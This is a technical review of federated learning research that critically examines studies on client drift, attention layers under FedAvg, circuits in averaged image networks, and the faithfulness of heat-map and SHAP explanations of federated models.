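The average usually gives more weight to clients with more examples, as Legate, Aljundi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Optimal Hydra*, note:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes client $k$'s parameters after local training, $n_k$ is its number of examples and $n$ is the total. If a client with 300 examples returns 2 for a parameter and a client with 100 examples returns 6, the new value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

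If every client took a single gradient step on all its data before each average, the result would match one step on the pooled data. With many steps, each client moves towards the parameters that suit its own data. Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, and two equally large clients have the losses $x^2$ and $3(x-4)^2$. The first client's loss is lowest at 0 and the second's at 4, so long local training followed by averaging gives 2, but the sum of the losses is lowest at 3. Li, Schmidt and colleagues call this client drift, meaning that the average of the clients' own best parameters is far from the best parameters for everyone.

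They also measured which layers drift most. If $m_i$ is the change that client $i$ makes to a layer in one round, their measure is

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \lVert m_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \sum_i m_i \rVert^2}$$

If two clients both make the change (1, 0), the measure is 2/4 = 0.5. If one makes the change (1, 0) and the other (−0.5, 0), the changes partly cancel and the measure rises to 1.25/0.25 = 5. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the early layers gave similar results with even and uneven data, while the final classification layers differed most between clients. Li, Schmidt and colleagues infer that FedAvg still learns good features from uneven data and that much of the trouble lies in the last layers.

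### The Dirichlet split

Researchers usually make the data uneven on purpose. For each class, they draw the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how equal the shares tend to be. The table gives illustrative shares of one class for ten clients, close to what each value of $\alpha$ typically produces.

| $\alpha$ | Clients' shares of one class, largest first (%) |
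|---|---|
| 100 | 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 |
| 1 | 30, 19, 14, 11, 9, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| 0.05 | 78, 16, 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A separate random draw divides each class among the clients, so the client with most of the cats may have no trucks. Researchers call such data non-IID because the clients' examples don't all come from the same distribution.

The value 1 may look like a neutral setting, but it only makes every possible set of shares equally likely, and most of those sets are quite unequal. With $K$ clients, the standard deviation of a share is

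$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)}{K\alpha + 1}}$$

With ten clients, each receives on average 10% of a class's examples. The standard deviation of that share is about 0.9 percentage points at $\alpha$ = 100, 9 points at $\alpha$ = 1 and 24 points at $\alpha$ = 0.05. Li, Schmidt and colleagues therefore used $\alpha$ = 100 for their even case. At $\alpha$ = 1, the client with the most examples of a class has on average 29% of them, and the client with the fewest has 1%. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, a client receives less than a thousandth of a given class about two thirds of the time.

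### Attention maps from averaged transformers

*FedTP* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that averaging might harm attention. It compared three versions of a vision transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens, on CIFAR-100 photographs with five clients. In the first, each client trained alone. In the second, the server averaged the whole model using FedAvg. In the third, each client kept its own query, key and value matrices, and the server averaged everything else.

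Li, Cai and colleagues drew heat maps with attention rollout, but took the maximum over heads instead of the average and discarded the lowest 30% of values. The maps from the first and third versions highlighted the objects in the pictures, while those from the FedAvg model did not look meaningful. The researchers concluded that averaging attention layers across clients with different data may ruin what each client has learned.

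The evidence is a few maps that people judged by eye, so it bears on whether the maps are plausible. Nobody removed the highlighted patches to see whether the predictions changed. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so a poor map doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the wrong part of the picture.

The accuracy figures don't settle this either. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with 50 clients. "Few classes" means each client had only two CIFAR-10 classes or ten CIFAR-100 classes.

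| Method | CIFAR-10, few classes | CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | CIFAR-100, few classes | CIFAR-100, $\alpha$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 84.55 | 69.94 | 55.91 | 27.87 |
| FedAvg | 50.42 | 61.85 | 34.02 | 38.64 |
| Own attention, rest averaged | 86.97 | 75.14 | 61.98 | 37.21 |
| FedTP | 90.31 | 81.24 | 68.05 | 46.35 |

Li, Cai and colleagues propose FedTP, in which a network on the server generates each client's query, key and value matrices from a short list of numbers that it learns for that client.

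FedAvg did much worse than separate training in three columns, but the comparison favours the separate models because each client's test pictures had the same mix of classes as its training pictures. A separate model trained on two classes had to tell only those two apart, whereas the FedAvg model had to choose among ten. In the last column, FedAvg beat separate training by almost 11 points and did slightly better than the version in which clients kept their own attention. This suggests that averaging does not ruin attention in general.

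A further experiment gives better evidence that attention layers matter. Li, Cai and colleagues used the same server network to generate other parts of the model for each client. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha$ = 0.3, accuracy was 46.35% with client-specific attention layers, 41.22% with normalisation layers, 35.65% with feed-forward layers and 33.95% with the whole encoder. Clients seem to benefit most from having their own attention layers. But those layers include the value matrices, so the gain may have little to do with where the model attends.

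### Freezing the queries and keys

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedFrozen*, treat the queries and keys, which set the attention weights, separately from the value matrix. They argue that drift in the queries and keys is more harmful than drift in the value matrix because it changes how the tokens interact.

FedAvg can give the shared model an attention score that no client had. Suppose one client multiplies its input by 1 to get the query and by 3 to get the key, while another uses 3 and 1. For an input of 1, both get an attention score of 3. FedAvg averages the multipliers to 2 and 2, so the shared model's score is 4. If the clients instead share the same attention weights and differ only in their value matrices, the averaged layer's output is exactly the average of the clients' outputs.

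For their proofs, Du and colleagues replace the softmax with linear attention:

$$O = \varphi(HW_Q)\,\varphi(HW_K)^\top H W_V$$

The rows of $H$ are the token vectors; $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values; and $\varphi$ makes the query and key entries positive. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights need not add up to 1. Once $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed, the output is a linear function of $W_V$, so the best $W_V$ is much easier to find, with no false minimum for training to get stuck in.

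Their method trains the whole model for a warm-up period, then freezes the queries and keys and continues with the rest. If the freeze comes after $\tau$ of $T$ rounds, the final error is at most

$$B_\tau + r^{\,T-\tau} R_\tau + C$$

Here $B_\tau$ is the error that remains because the frozen queries and keys are imperfect. $R_\tau$ is how far the value matrix is from its best setting, and it shrinks by a factor $r$ (less than 1) in each later round. More training doesn't reduce the constant $C$. Freezing early leaves $B_\tau$ large, while freezing late leaves few rounds to train the value matrix and exposes the queries and keys to more drift.

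Du and colleagues simulated this with ten clients whose token vectors were centred on different points. After each round, they calculated the lowest loss that any value matrix could achieve with the current queries and keys. This loss fell steadily when all clients had the same distribution, but fell at first and then rose when the distributions differed. Within the linear model, this is good evidence that local training on uneven data eventually makes the queries and keys worse.

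The results on real pictures are less convincing. Du and colleagues tested pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, each with three values of $\alpha$. FedFrozen was more accurate than FedAvg in eight of the nine settings, but by less than 1 point in seven of them. The largest gain was 2.4 points, on CIFAR-100 with $\alpha$ = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with the same $\alpha$, where drift should also be strong, FedFrozen was slightly worse (90.4% against 90.7%). The results table has no error margins. The main comparison also doesn't include a model with a different part of the same size frozen, so the gains could come from freezing in general.

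The theory also doesn't fully match these models, because freezing the query and key matrices of a deep transformer doesn't fix its attention weights. From the second layer on, the weights depend on token vectors changed by earlier layers, which can still learn. FedFrozen reduced the data sent between clients and server by about 13% for one of the image models, which suggests that most of its parameters kept training after the freeze.

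A finding by Legate and colleagues fits poorly with the focus on queries and keys. To choose attention heads for each client when fine-tuning language models, they added up the squared gradients of each head's query, key and value matrices. The value term was so much larger that they dropped the other two. By this measure, a client's data most strongly affects the value matrices, which FedFrozen leaves free to drift. This doesn't refute Du and colleagues, because a small change in a query can still shift attention a lot, but the size of the drift alone can't support their argument.

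*FedTP* compares pictures of attention, and *FedFrozen* measures losses and accuracies of whole models. Neither tests whether the tokens with large attention weights had more causal influence on the predictions, or whether uneven data changed that.

### Circuits in federated image networks

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) intervenes on the internals of federated models, though these are small convolutional networks with no attention. Such a network passes an image through layers of channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. A final linear layer turns the responses of the last channels into a score for each class.

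Uneven data can spoil a federated model even when every client has learned the same thing. For example, two clients might each train a network with two hidden units to copy its input. One network passes the input through the first unit, with weights of 1 into and out of it, and doesn't use the second. The other does the reverse. Both copy the input perfectly, but averaging them gives a network with weights of 0.5 everywhere. Each unit then passes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the input, so the output is half of what it should be. The study's question is whether averaging erases what the clients learned in a similar way, or whether the shared model still contains it but fails to use it.

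The researchers trained ten clients for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and weighted every client equally in the average. To get small, testable circuits, they set 99.9% of each client's weights to zero during local training, but they also kept at least four weights in every channel. The simpler of their two architectures has 448 channels and about 411,000 weights, so at least 1,792 weights remained and its actual sparsity was at most about 99.6%. They repeated the main tests on ordinary dense networks.

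To find the circuit for a class, they froze a trained network and gave each channel a gate with a number $g_j$. The channel is on if $g_j$ is positive and off otherwise. Training adjusts the gates to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + 0.01 \sum_j \sigma(g_j)$$

The second term rewards switching channels off, and the channels that remain form the circuit. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of channels they share in each layer by the number that appear in either, then averaging over layers. For example, if the circuits keep channels {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} in a layer, their overlap in that layer is 2/6, or 0.33.

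The table gives the approximate overlaps for the simpler architecture on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Even data | $\alpha$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same client, consecutive rounds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Different clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Client and shared model | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Different clients, dense networks | 0.70 | 0.38 |

With uneven data, each client's circuits were still stable from round to round, but they differed much more between clients. The dense networks showed the same pattern, so extreme sparsity doesn't explain it.

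Part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.45 may come from clients that had little data for some classes. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, most clients have almost no pictures of a given class, but the researchers searched for all ten circuits in every client's network, using a balanced set of pictures from the full training data. If a client never saw cats, the gates had to select its "cat circuit" from a network that had learned other things. The average overlap does not separate these cases from those where clients learned the same class differently.

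The shared model's circuits also overlapped more with the clients' circuits (0.55) than the clients' did with each other (0.45), which the study presents as a sign that averaging doesn't reduce the circuits to noise. The overlaps are much too large to be due to chance. But any compromise tends to be closer to each side than the sides are to each other, so the difference doesn't show that the shared circuits still work. For example, the circuits {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} have an overlap of 0.33 with each other, but each has an overlap of 0.6 with the compromise {2, 3, 4, 5}.

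### Circuits for classes the model never predicts

The most striking result concerns classes that the shared model had stopped recognising. To test sufficiency, the researchers kept only a circuit's channels and measured accuracy on pictures of its class. To test necessity, they removed those channels from the full model and measured accuracy again. The table shows half of the CIFAR-10 classes at $\alpha$ = 0.05.

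| Class | Channels in the circuit | Full model | Full model without the circuit | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Cat | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Airplane | 43 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Truck | 46 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Bird | 42 | 82.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% |

The study concludes that working circuits for cats and deer still exist and that the model fails to route pictures through them properly.

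A circuit can get 100% in a simpler way. In a hypothetical network, every picture gives the first channel a value of about 1 and the second about 2. The "cat" score is the first value, and the "dog" score is twice the second. Every picture then scores about 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the full model never answers "cat". If the gates switch off the second channel, the "dog" score drops to 0 and the model labels every picture "cat". The first channel then counts as a cat circuit with perfect sufficiency, although it can't distinguish a cat from a truck.

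The gate search could easily find circuits like this. The sufficiency score counts only pictures of the target class, so calling every other picture a cat doesn't lower the score. The final layer stays in place during the search, and the penalty favours small circuits, which also favours a constant answer. Whether the search finds such circuits depends largely on which pictures the researchers used to fit the gates. They drew them from a balanced pool, but it's unclear from the description whether the prediction error for a cat circuit included pictures of other classes.

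The scores themselves are suspicious. The same architecture trained on even data classified only 68.3% of pictures correctly, so it is hard to believe that a worse model contains ten circuits, each with a few dozen channels, that recognise their classes in any useful sense with 99.9% to 100% accuracy. Running the cat circuit on pictures of dogs and trucks would settle the matter, but the study reports no such test. It also doesn't repeat the gate search on an untrained network, which matters because Sutter and colleagues showed for language models that a flexible enough search can find a perfect match in a network that has learned nothing.

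The necessity test can't supply the missing evidence. The model already got every cat and deer wrong, so removing the circuit could not lower its accuracy on them. Removing the truck circuit cut accuracy on trucks from 80.1% to zero, which shows that those channels matter to the answer "truck". But removing channels that raise the "truck" score for every picture would have the same effect. There is also no comparison with removing 46 other channels. On Fashion-MNIST, some circuits were clearly not necessary. Without the ankle boot circuit, the simpler architecture still recognised 85.8% of ankle boots, down from 98.5%.

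The claim about routing goes even further beyond the evidence. In this kind of network, every picture passes through all the channels, and the experiments don't measure anything that directs pictures to one circuit or another.

### Replacing the output layer

The other experiments in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* support a more modest version of its argument. The researchers froze everything except the output layer and trained a linear probe on the last hidden vectors, using the full training set. In a separate test, they retrained the existing output layer on 200 images, 20 per class. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

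| Network and data | Original model | Linear probe | Output layer retrained on 200 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, even | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Sparse, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| Sparse, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| Sparse, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |
| Dense, even | 74.2 | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| Dense, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 60.7 |

The probe here has the same form as the output layer, so it is in effect a new output layer trained on plenty of data. The original output layer caused much of the lost accuracy. With new output layers, the gap between models trained on even and very uneven data shrank from 25.2 points to 3.8 in the sparse networks and from 24.3 to 8.4 in the dense ones. Uneven data therefore seems to harm the features of ordinary, dense networks more than the sparse results suggest.

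Retraining on only 200 pictures accounts for some of the 15 points that were still missing afterward. The same retraining lowered the accuracy of the dense model with even data by 11.5 points, although that model needed no repair. The researchers took the missing 15 points as a sign that the features had degraded too, but the probe gives a better estimate of how much they degraded.

A plausible cause is that training on clients without cats lowers the output layer's "cat" score, because the correct answer for every picture they have is something else. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, most clients lower the score for any given class in this way, so the averaged model scores it too low as well. This would fit the finding of Li, Schmidt and colleagues that clients differ most in the final layers. If this explanation is right, adding a constant to the "cat" score might recover many of the missed cats. The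 study doesn't test this, so its results can't distinguish a simple bias against some classes from a deeper mismatch between the features and the output layer.

The probe also doesn't fully support the word "preserved". The researchers didn't probe the clients' networks before averaging, so they can't tell how much information averaging lost. They didn't probe an untrained network either. The last hidden layer of the simpler architecture has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs would probably do better than chance even on random features.

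### Translating features between models

To compare the models' features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on two shared models at once, one from even data and one from $\alpha$ = 0.05. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but both used the same 2,048 features, of which 2,021 were active in both models. The training encourages this overlap because features found in one model's vector for a picture must also reconstruct the other model's vector for it. The test for sharing is also lenient, since a feature counts as shared if it is active at all in both models.

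The encoder and decoder can also translate vectors from one model to the other. The even model's output layer reached 59.0% accuracy with vectors translated from the uneven model, against 64.2% with its own vectors after the same reconstruction. The uneven model's output layer reached only 36.5% with translated vectors, against 40.5% with its own. This agrees with the probe result that the uneven model's output layer is its weaker part. But the scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on vectors from the test pictures and describe no separate pictures for measuring accuracy.

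They also fitted a linear translation from the uneven model's vectors to the even model's. The even model's output layer classified only 12.7% of pictures correctly from the uneven model's vectors without the translation, and 66.3% with it. The study takes the 12.7% as a sign of misalignment, but two separately trained networks usually arrange their features differently even when both work well, so one network's output layer would be expected to fail on the other's vectors. For the uneven model, what matters is whether its output layer fits its own features.

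The 66.3% is not independent evidence either, because a linear translation followed by a linear output layer is itself a linear classifier, so the experiment largely repeats the probe. Together, these results are good evidence that much of the class information is still present in the shared model and that its output layer uses it badly. The evidence that the clients' circuits survive averaging is the sufficiency scores, but a circuit that always gives the same answer could also achieve those scores.

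## Whether explanations of federated models stay faithful

Uneven client data can leave a federated model with worse predictions and a badly fitted output layer, but an explanation of a bad model can still be faithful. Studies of federated explanations often confuse faithfulness with whether the explanation matches that of a centrally trained model, or with whether different clients' explanations agree.

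Faithful explanations of a shared model and a central model, trained on pooled data, can differ even when the two models give the same score. Suppose the shared model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the central model computes $2x_1$. Their scores are equal whenever the features are equal, as in the input (1, 1). For that input, a faithful explanation divides the shared model's score equally between the features but credits the central model's score entirely to $x_1$.

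Clients can also explain the shared model differently and still be correct. If one client's cases look like (1, 0) and another's like (0, 1), they will attribute the same score of 1 to different features. Clients that all use the same faulty method can also agree on a wrong explanation.

### Heat maps for a deepfake detector

Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, tested whether heat maps stay faithful to the federated model. They trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, to classify pictures of faces as real or fake. The pictures came from a collection of 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fake videos for each of five manipulation methods. They trained one model on all the data and four others with FedAvg on five clients, one at each Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

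The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, not attention weights. Late in the network, each channel is a 7 by 7 grid of responses that covers the whole picture. Grad-CAM adds up these grids, weighting each by how much a rise in its responses would raise the score of the chosen class, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the grid of channel $k$ and $w_k$ is the average gradient over that grid. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and values of 4 and 1 at some spot, the heat there is 1.8. With values of 1 and 4, the total is −0.3, but the map shows 0, so net evidence against the class does not appear.

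To test the maps, Shahid and Mehboob replaced the hottest 10% of pixels with the picture's average colour, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The AOPC is the average fall in the probability of "fake". They also compared each federated map with the central model's map of the same picture by dividing the area in the hottest 20% of both maps by the area in the hottest 20% of either.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AOPC | Standard deviation of AOPC | Overlap with central maps |
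|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | 0.0694 | 0.3082 | |
| Federated, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.1657 | 0.3482 | 0.513 |
| Federated, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.1080 | 0.3005 | 0.547 |
| Federated, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.0492 | 0.2827 | 0.534 |
| Federated, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 78.42% | −0.0104 | 0.0555 | 0.132 |

They conclude that federated training preserves or improves faithfulness until the data become extremely uneven, and that the explanations then break down. Accuracy and overlap drop suddenly at $\alpha$ = 0.1, but the AOPC falls by 0.058, 0.059 and 0.060 from one setting to the next, which looks more like a steady decline than a threshold.

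In one passage of their discussion, they also place $\alpha$ = 0.3 above the central baseline, although its value of 0.0492 is below the baseline's 0.0694. They advise that federated training is safe for explanations when $\alpha$ is at least 0.3, even though elsewhere they report a small but statistically significant drop at 0.3.

Shahid and Mehboob report a perfect rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the loss of AOPC, with p < 0.001, but an exact test on four settings cannot give a p-value that small. Four settings can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the predicted order would occur by chance once in 24 times, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. The reported value probably comes from the usual approximation, which divides by $1 - \rho^2$. This is zero for a perfect correlation, so the approximation gives p = 0 however few settings there are.

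The comparisons of individual settings with the baseline use 12,037 test images, enough to make very small differences statistically significant. But Shahid and Mehboob report only one trained model and one random split of the data per setting. Another split could give the clients quite different data, especially at $\alpha$ = 0.1.

### What a masked face does to the score

More seriously, the AOPC also depends on how each model responds to masked pictures in general. Shahid and Mehboob measured the probability of "fake" on every test picture, including the real ones. The last step masks the whole picture, so the heat map can't affect the result, which depends only on the model's output for a single-colour picture.

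Two hypothetical models classify every picture with full confidence on a test set where five in six pictures are fake. Neither changes its answers during the first five masking steps. In the last five, model A gives every picture a 0.9 probability of being fake, and model B gives 0.5. Their mean AOPCs are then −0.03 and 0.17. The gap between these scores is about as wide as the whole range in the deepfake study, even though the heat maps did not affect either score.

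There is no evidence that this happened in the real models, but the comparison can't rule it out. A simple remedy is to repeat the masking on the same model in reverse order, coolest pixels first, and subtract the result. This largely cancels out the model's general response to masking. Masking random pixels would also give a useful baseline.

The result at $\alpha$ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.0555, against about 0.3 for the other models, so masking hardly changed this model's confidence on most pictures. If the output barely depends on the face, any ranking of pixels will score close to zero. The mean of −0.0104 may therefore reveal little about the explanations, and it is poor evidence for Shahid and Mehboob's view that these heat maps point the wrong way.

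The model's 78.42% accuracy also fits this reading. If the test pictures have the same mix of real and fake as the videos, a model that always answers "fake" would be right about 83% of the time. The warning against relying on the tested model's heat maps still holds, but its predictions are just as unreliable.

Shahid and Mehboob also did not train a federated model on evenly split data. At $\alpha$ = 1.0, which they call nearly even, a client's share of a class has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points around an average of 20% when there are five clients. The rise in AOPC from 0.0694 to 0.1657 could come from averaging, the uneven data, or chance differences between two training runs.

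### Federated training on even data

In an older study, *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) cover the missing case, where clients hold equal shares of data with similar contents. They trained 128 models on 11 sets of images and time series and explained them with nine attribution methods, none of which uses attention weights. The methods include gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and masking one region at a time.

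They compared ordinary training to training with FedAvg, with differential privacy, and with both. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise during training.

FedAvg usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and its heat maps were often smoother than those from ordinary training. Saifullah and colleagues measured smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring scores. A smoother map is easier to read and therefore more plausible, but smoothness does not make it more faithful. A map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly smooth however the model made its decision.

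Their masking test is better designed than the one in the deepfake study because it measures the difference between masking the most important regions first and masking the least important first. On this test, FedAvg had no consistent advantage over ordinary training across the image datasets, though it ranked higher on medical and synthetic images. The results are average ranks, so they don't show how large any difference was, but they give no sign that averaging by itself makes these explanations much less faithful.

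Differential privacy did more damage. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 87.3% to 59.0% on a dataset of 256 kinds of object, and adding FedAvg raised it only to 61.8%. Across the datasets, differential privacy also made the heat maps noisier and usually less faithful. Saifullah and colleagues found that adding FedAvg often reduced these effects, but that the explanations were still less faithful in many cases.

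They also write in their discussion that the combination often gave smoother maps than even ordinary training. This conflicts with their own results, where both settings with differential privacy gave less smooth maps than ordinary training in almost every comparison. It would be safer to claim only that the combination often gave smoother maps than differential privacy alone.

### Explanations that differ because the models differ

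One synthetic dataset in the same study shows why a mismatch with the central model's explanation is weak evidence that a federated model's explanation is unfaithful. The class of each picture depends on which shapes it contains, so the researchers knew which shapes were relevant. For one picture, the central model's heat map highlighted a rectangle and a star, while the FedAvg model's map highlighted only rectangles. The FedAvg map is incomplete if that model also used the star, but correct if the model had learned to rely on rectangles alone. Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained models may learn different cues even when they perform equally well.

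The overlap scores in the deepfake study have the same limitation. The federated models at $\alpha$ = 1.0 and $\alpha$ = 0.3 had similar overlaps with the central maps (0.513 and 0.534) but very different masking scores (AOPCs of 0.1657 and 0.0492), so similarity to the central maps did not predict the masking score. An overlap of 0.513 means that two maps share about 68% of their hottest pixels. Two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.11, so the 0.132 at $\alpha$ = 0.1 is close to chance. The study lacks the overlap between two central models trained from different random seeds, which would show how much difference to expect from the seed alone.

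With a simple enough model, one can separate a change in the model from an error in the explanation. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a logistic regression to detect abnormal behaviour in connected devices, some of them medical. They explained it with SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For most networks SHAP is an approximation, but for the score of a logistic regression it has an exact formula:

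$$\phi_j(x) = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average value. A feature with a coefficient of 2, a value of 3 and an average of 1 contributes 4 to the score. To compare two models, the researchers took the average size of each feature's contribution across abnormal records from medical devices and calculated the shift:

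$$\Delta_j = |\phi_j|_{\text{federated}} - |\phi_j|_{\text{central}}$$

They report that federated training increased the contributions of some network traffic features and changed the balance between physiological and behavioural features. Since the formula is exact, this shift reflects a real difference between the two models, and each explanation can be faithful to its own model's score.

The predictions changed far more than the AUC suggests. The share of abnormal records that the model caught fell from 0.993 to 0.530 overall, and from 0.995 to 0.290 among medical devices. The AUC stayed at 0.995 because the federated model still ranked abnormal records above normal ones, but many abnormal records no longer reached the fixed threshold of 0.5.

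SHAP can miss a change like this completely. A logistic regression also adds a constant, $b$, to every score. Lowering $b$ doesn't change the order of the records or any $\phi_j$, but it can push many abnormal records below the threshold. The results don't show how much of the loss came from the constant. But a hospital that monitored only the feature contributions could miss that its model had stopped raising most of its alarms.

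The size of the shift also depends on when training stops. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues found that the federated model performed well in some earlier rounds, but its final version missed many medical anomalies. Explaining the model from one of those earlier rounds might have given a different shift.

### Bringing clients' explanations into line

When clients attribute the same kind of prediction to different features, researchers call it explanation drift. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, present a method for reducing it, xFedAlign. Ordinary federated training of the main model continues unchanged. Alongside it, each client trains a surrogate, a smaller model that imitates the main model's predictions, and explains that instead. One round works as follows:

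1. The client trains its copy of the main model on its own data.
2. Every second round, it trains the surrogate to reproduce the main model's output probabilities.
3. It calculates attributions for the surrogate with a version of Integrated Gradients, scales them to add up to 1 and averages them for each class.
4. It keeps only the highest scores, adds some noise to protect privacy and sends them to the server.
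5. The server takes the median score for each feature and scales the results to add up to 1. This shared explanation, called the Global Explanation Prior, goes back to the clients.
6. Each client adjusts its surrogate to bring its explanation closer to the shared one.

The last step uses a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two explanations. The full objective for client $i$ is

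$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{surrogate}} + b \sum_c \text{JSD}\big(E_i^{c} \,\|\, \Pi^{c}\big)$$

where $E_i^c$ is the client's average explanation for class $c$, $\Pi^c$ is the shared one, and $a$ and $b$ set how much the added terms count. The drift index is the average of the same divergence over all clients and classes.

Suppose three clients explain "negative" film reviews with three words.

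| | waste | boring | slow | Divergence from shared explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Client B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Client C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.237 |
| Shared explanation | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | |

The medians are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their total of 0.9 gives the last row. The drift index is about 0.08, almost all of it from client C. The penalty will mainly push client C's surrogate towards "waste", even if "slow" was the word that mattered in that client's reviews.

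xFedAlign uses the median partly for security, because a malicious client could send a false explanation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 1.6% of the 128 highest-scoring pixels changed when 20% of the clients were malicious, compared with 38.3% for the other methods. This advantage disappeared when 40% were malicious. But the median treats an honest minority with unusual data the same way as a dishonest one.

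### Results with and without the penalty

Wasif and colleagues tested xFedAlign with eight clients on six datasets. The table shows the results for uneven data ($\alpha$ = 0.1). "Separate" means each client explained the model without sharing anything. The deletion and insertion scores are the average heights of their respective curves, so lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Dataset | Accuracy: FedAvg / separate / xFedAlign | Drift: separate / xFedAlign | Deletion: separate / xFedAlign | Insertion: separate / xFedAlign |
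|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.930 / 0.927 / 0.930 | 0.110 / 0.076 | 0.337 / 0.170 | 0.737 / 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 0.460 / 0.473 / 0.460 | 0.028 / 0.027 | 0.189 / 0.119 | 0.293 / 0.327 |
| AG News, topics | 0.707 / 0.706 / 0.710 | 0.263 / 0.166 | 0.282 / 0.263 | 0.748 / 0.735 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 0.550 / 0.610 / 0.702 | 0.129 / 0.043 | 0.512 / 0.485 | 0.543 / 0.568 |
| Adult, incomes | 0.797 / 0.751 / 0.799 | 0.059 / 0.004 | 0.733 / 0.609 | 0.763 / 0.772 |
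| German Credit, loans | 0.315 / 0.635 / 0.725 | 0.072 / 0.012 | 0.506 / 0.478 | 0.514 / 0.627 |

Drift and deletion scores improved on every dataset, and insertion scores improved on all but AG News. The accuracies are puzzling, though. Wasif and colleagues say the penalty doesn't affect the main model, and explaining a model separately can't affect it either, so all three accuracies in a row should be about equal. But they range from 0.315 to 0.725 on German Credit and from 0.464 to 0.779 on a set of brain scans. The reported standard deviations are too small to explain these differences.

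Those runs must have differed in more than their explanations. Deletion and insertion scores depend on the model's confidence, so for German Credit and IMDb the table probably compares explanations of quite different models. MNIST is a cleaner comparison because the accuracies nearly match, and the deletion score still falls by half.

Even there, something other than agreement between clients improved the deletion score. Wasif and colleagues varied only the strength of the penalty on MNIST.

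| Weight of the penalty | Drift | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0925 | 0.1715 | 0.9006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0876 | 0.1699 | 0.8999 |
| 0.2 | 0.0841 | 0.1691 | 0.9001 |
| 0.4 | 0.0793 | 0.1690 | 0.8996 |

A stronger penalty made the clients agree more, but the deletion and insertion scores stayed the same within the margin of error. Without the penalty, the deletion score was already about 0.17. The improvement over separate explanations must therefore come from another part of the method, most likely the surrogate and the way it produces attributions.

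The drift index is also questionable because it uses a different reference for each method. For xFedAlign, it measures the distance to the shared explanation, which the clients train towards. For separate explanations, it measures the distance to their plain average, and for a third method it uses another reference. Some of the difference between methods could come from the choice of reference.

Adding noise to the clients' messages lowered the index from 0.133 to 0.082, a much larger effect than the penalty had. Wasif and colleagues suggest that mild noise smooths out the peculiarities of individual clients. As they describe the method, however, the 128 scores that a client sends for each class add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.008. The standard noise level of 0.1 would be far larger than most of them. Either the software scales the scores differently or the shared explanation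 contains a lot of noise.

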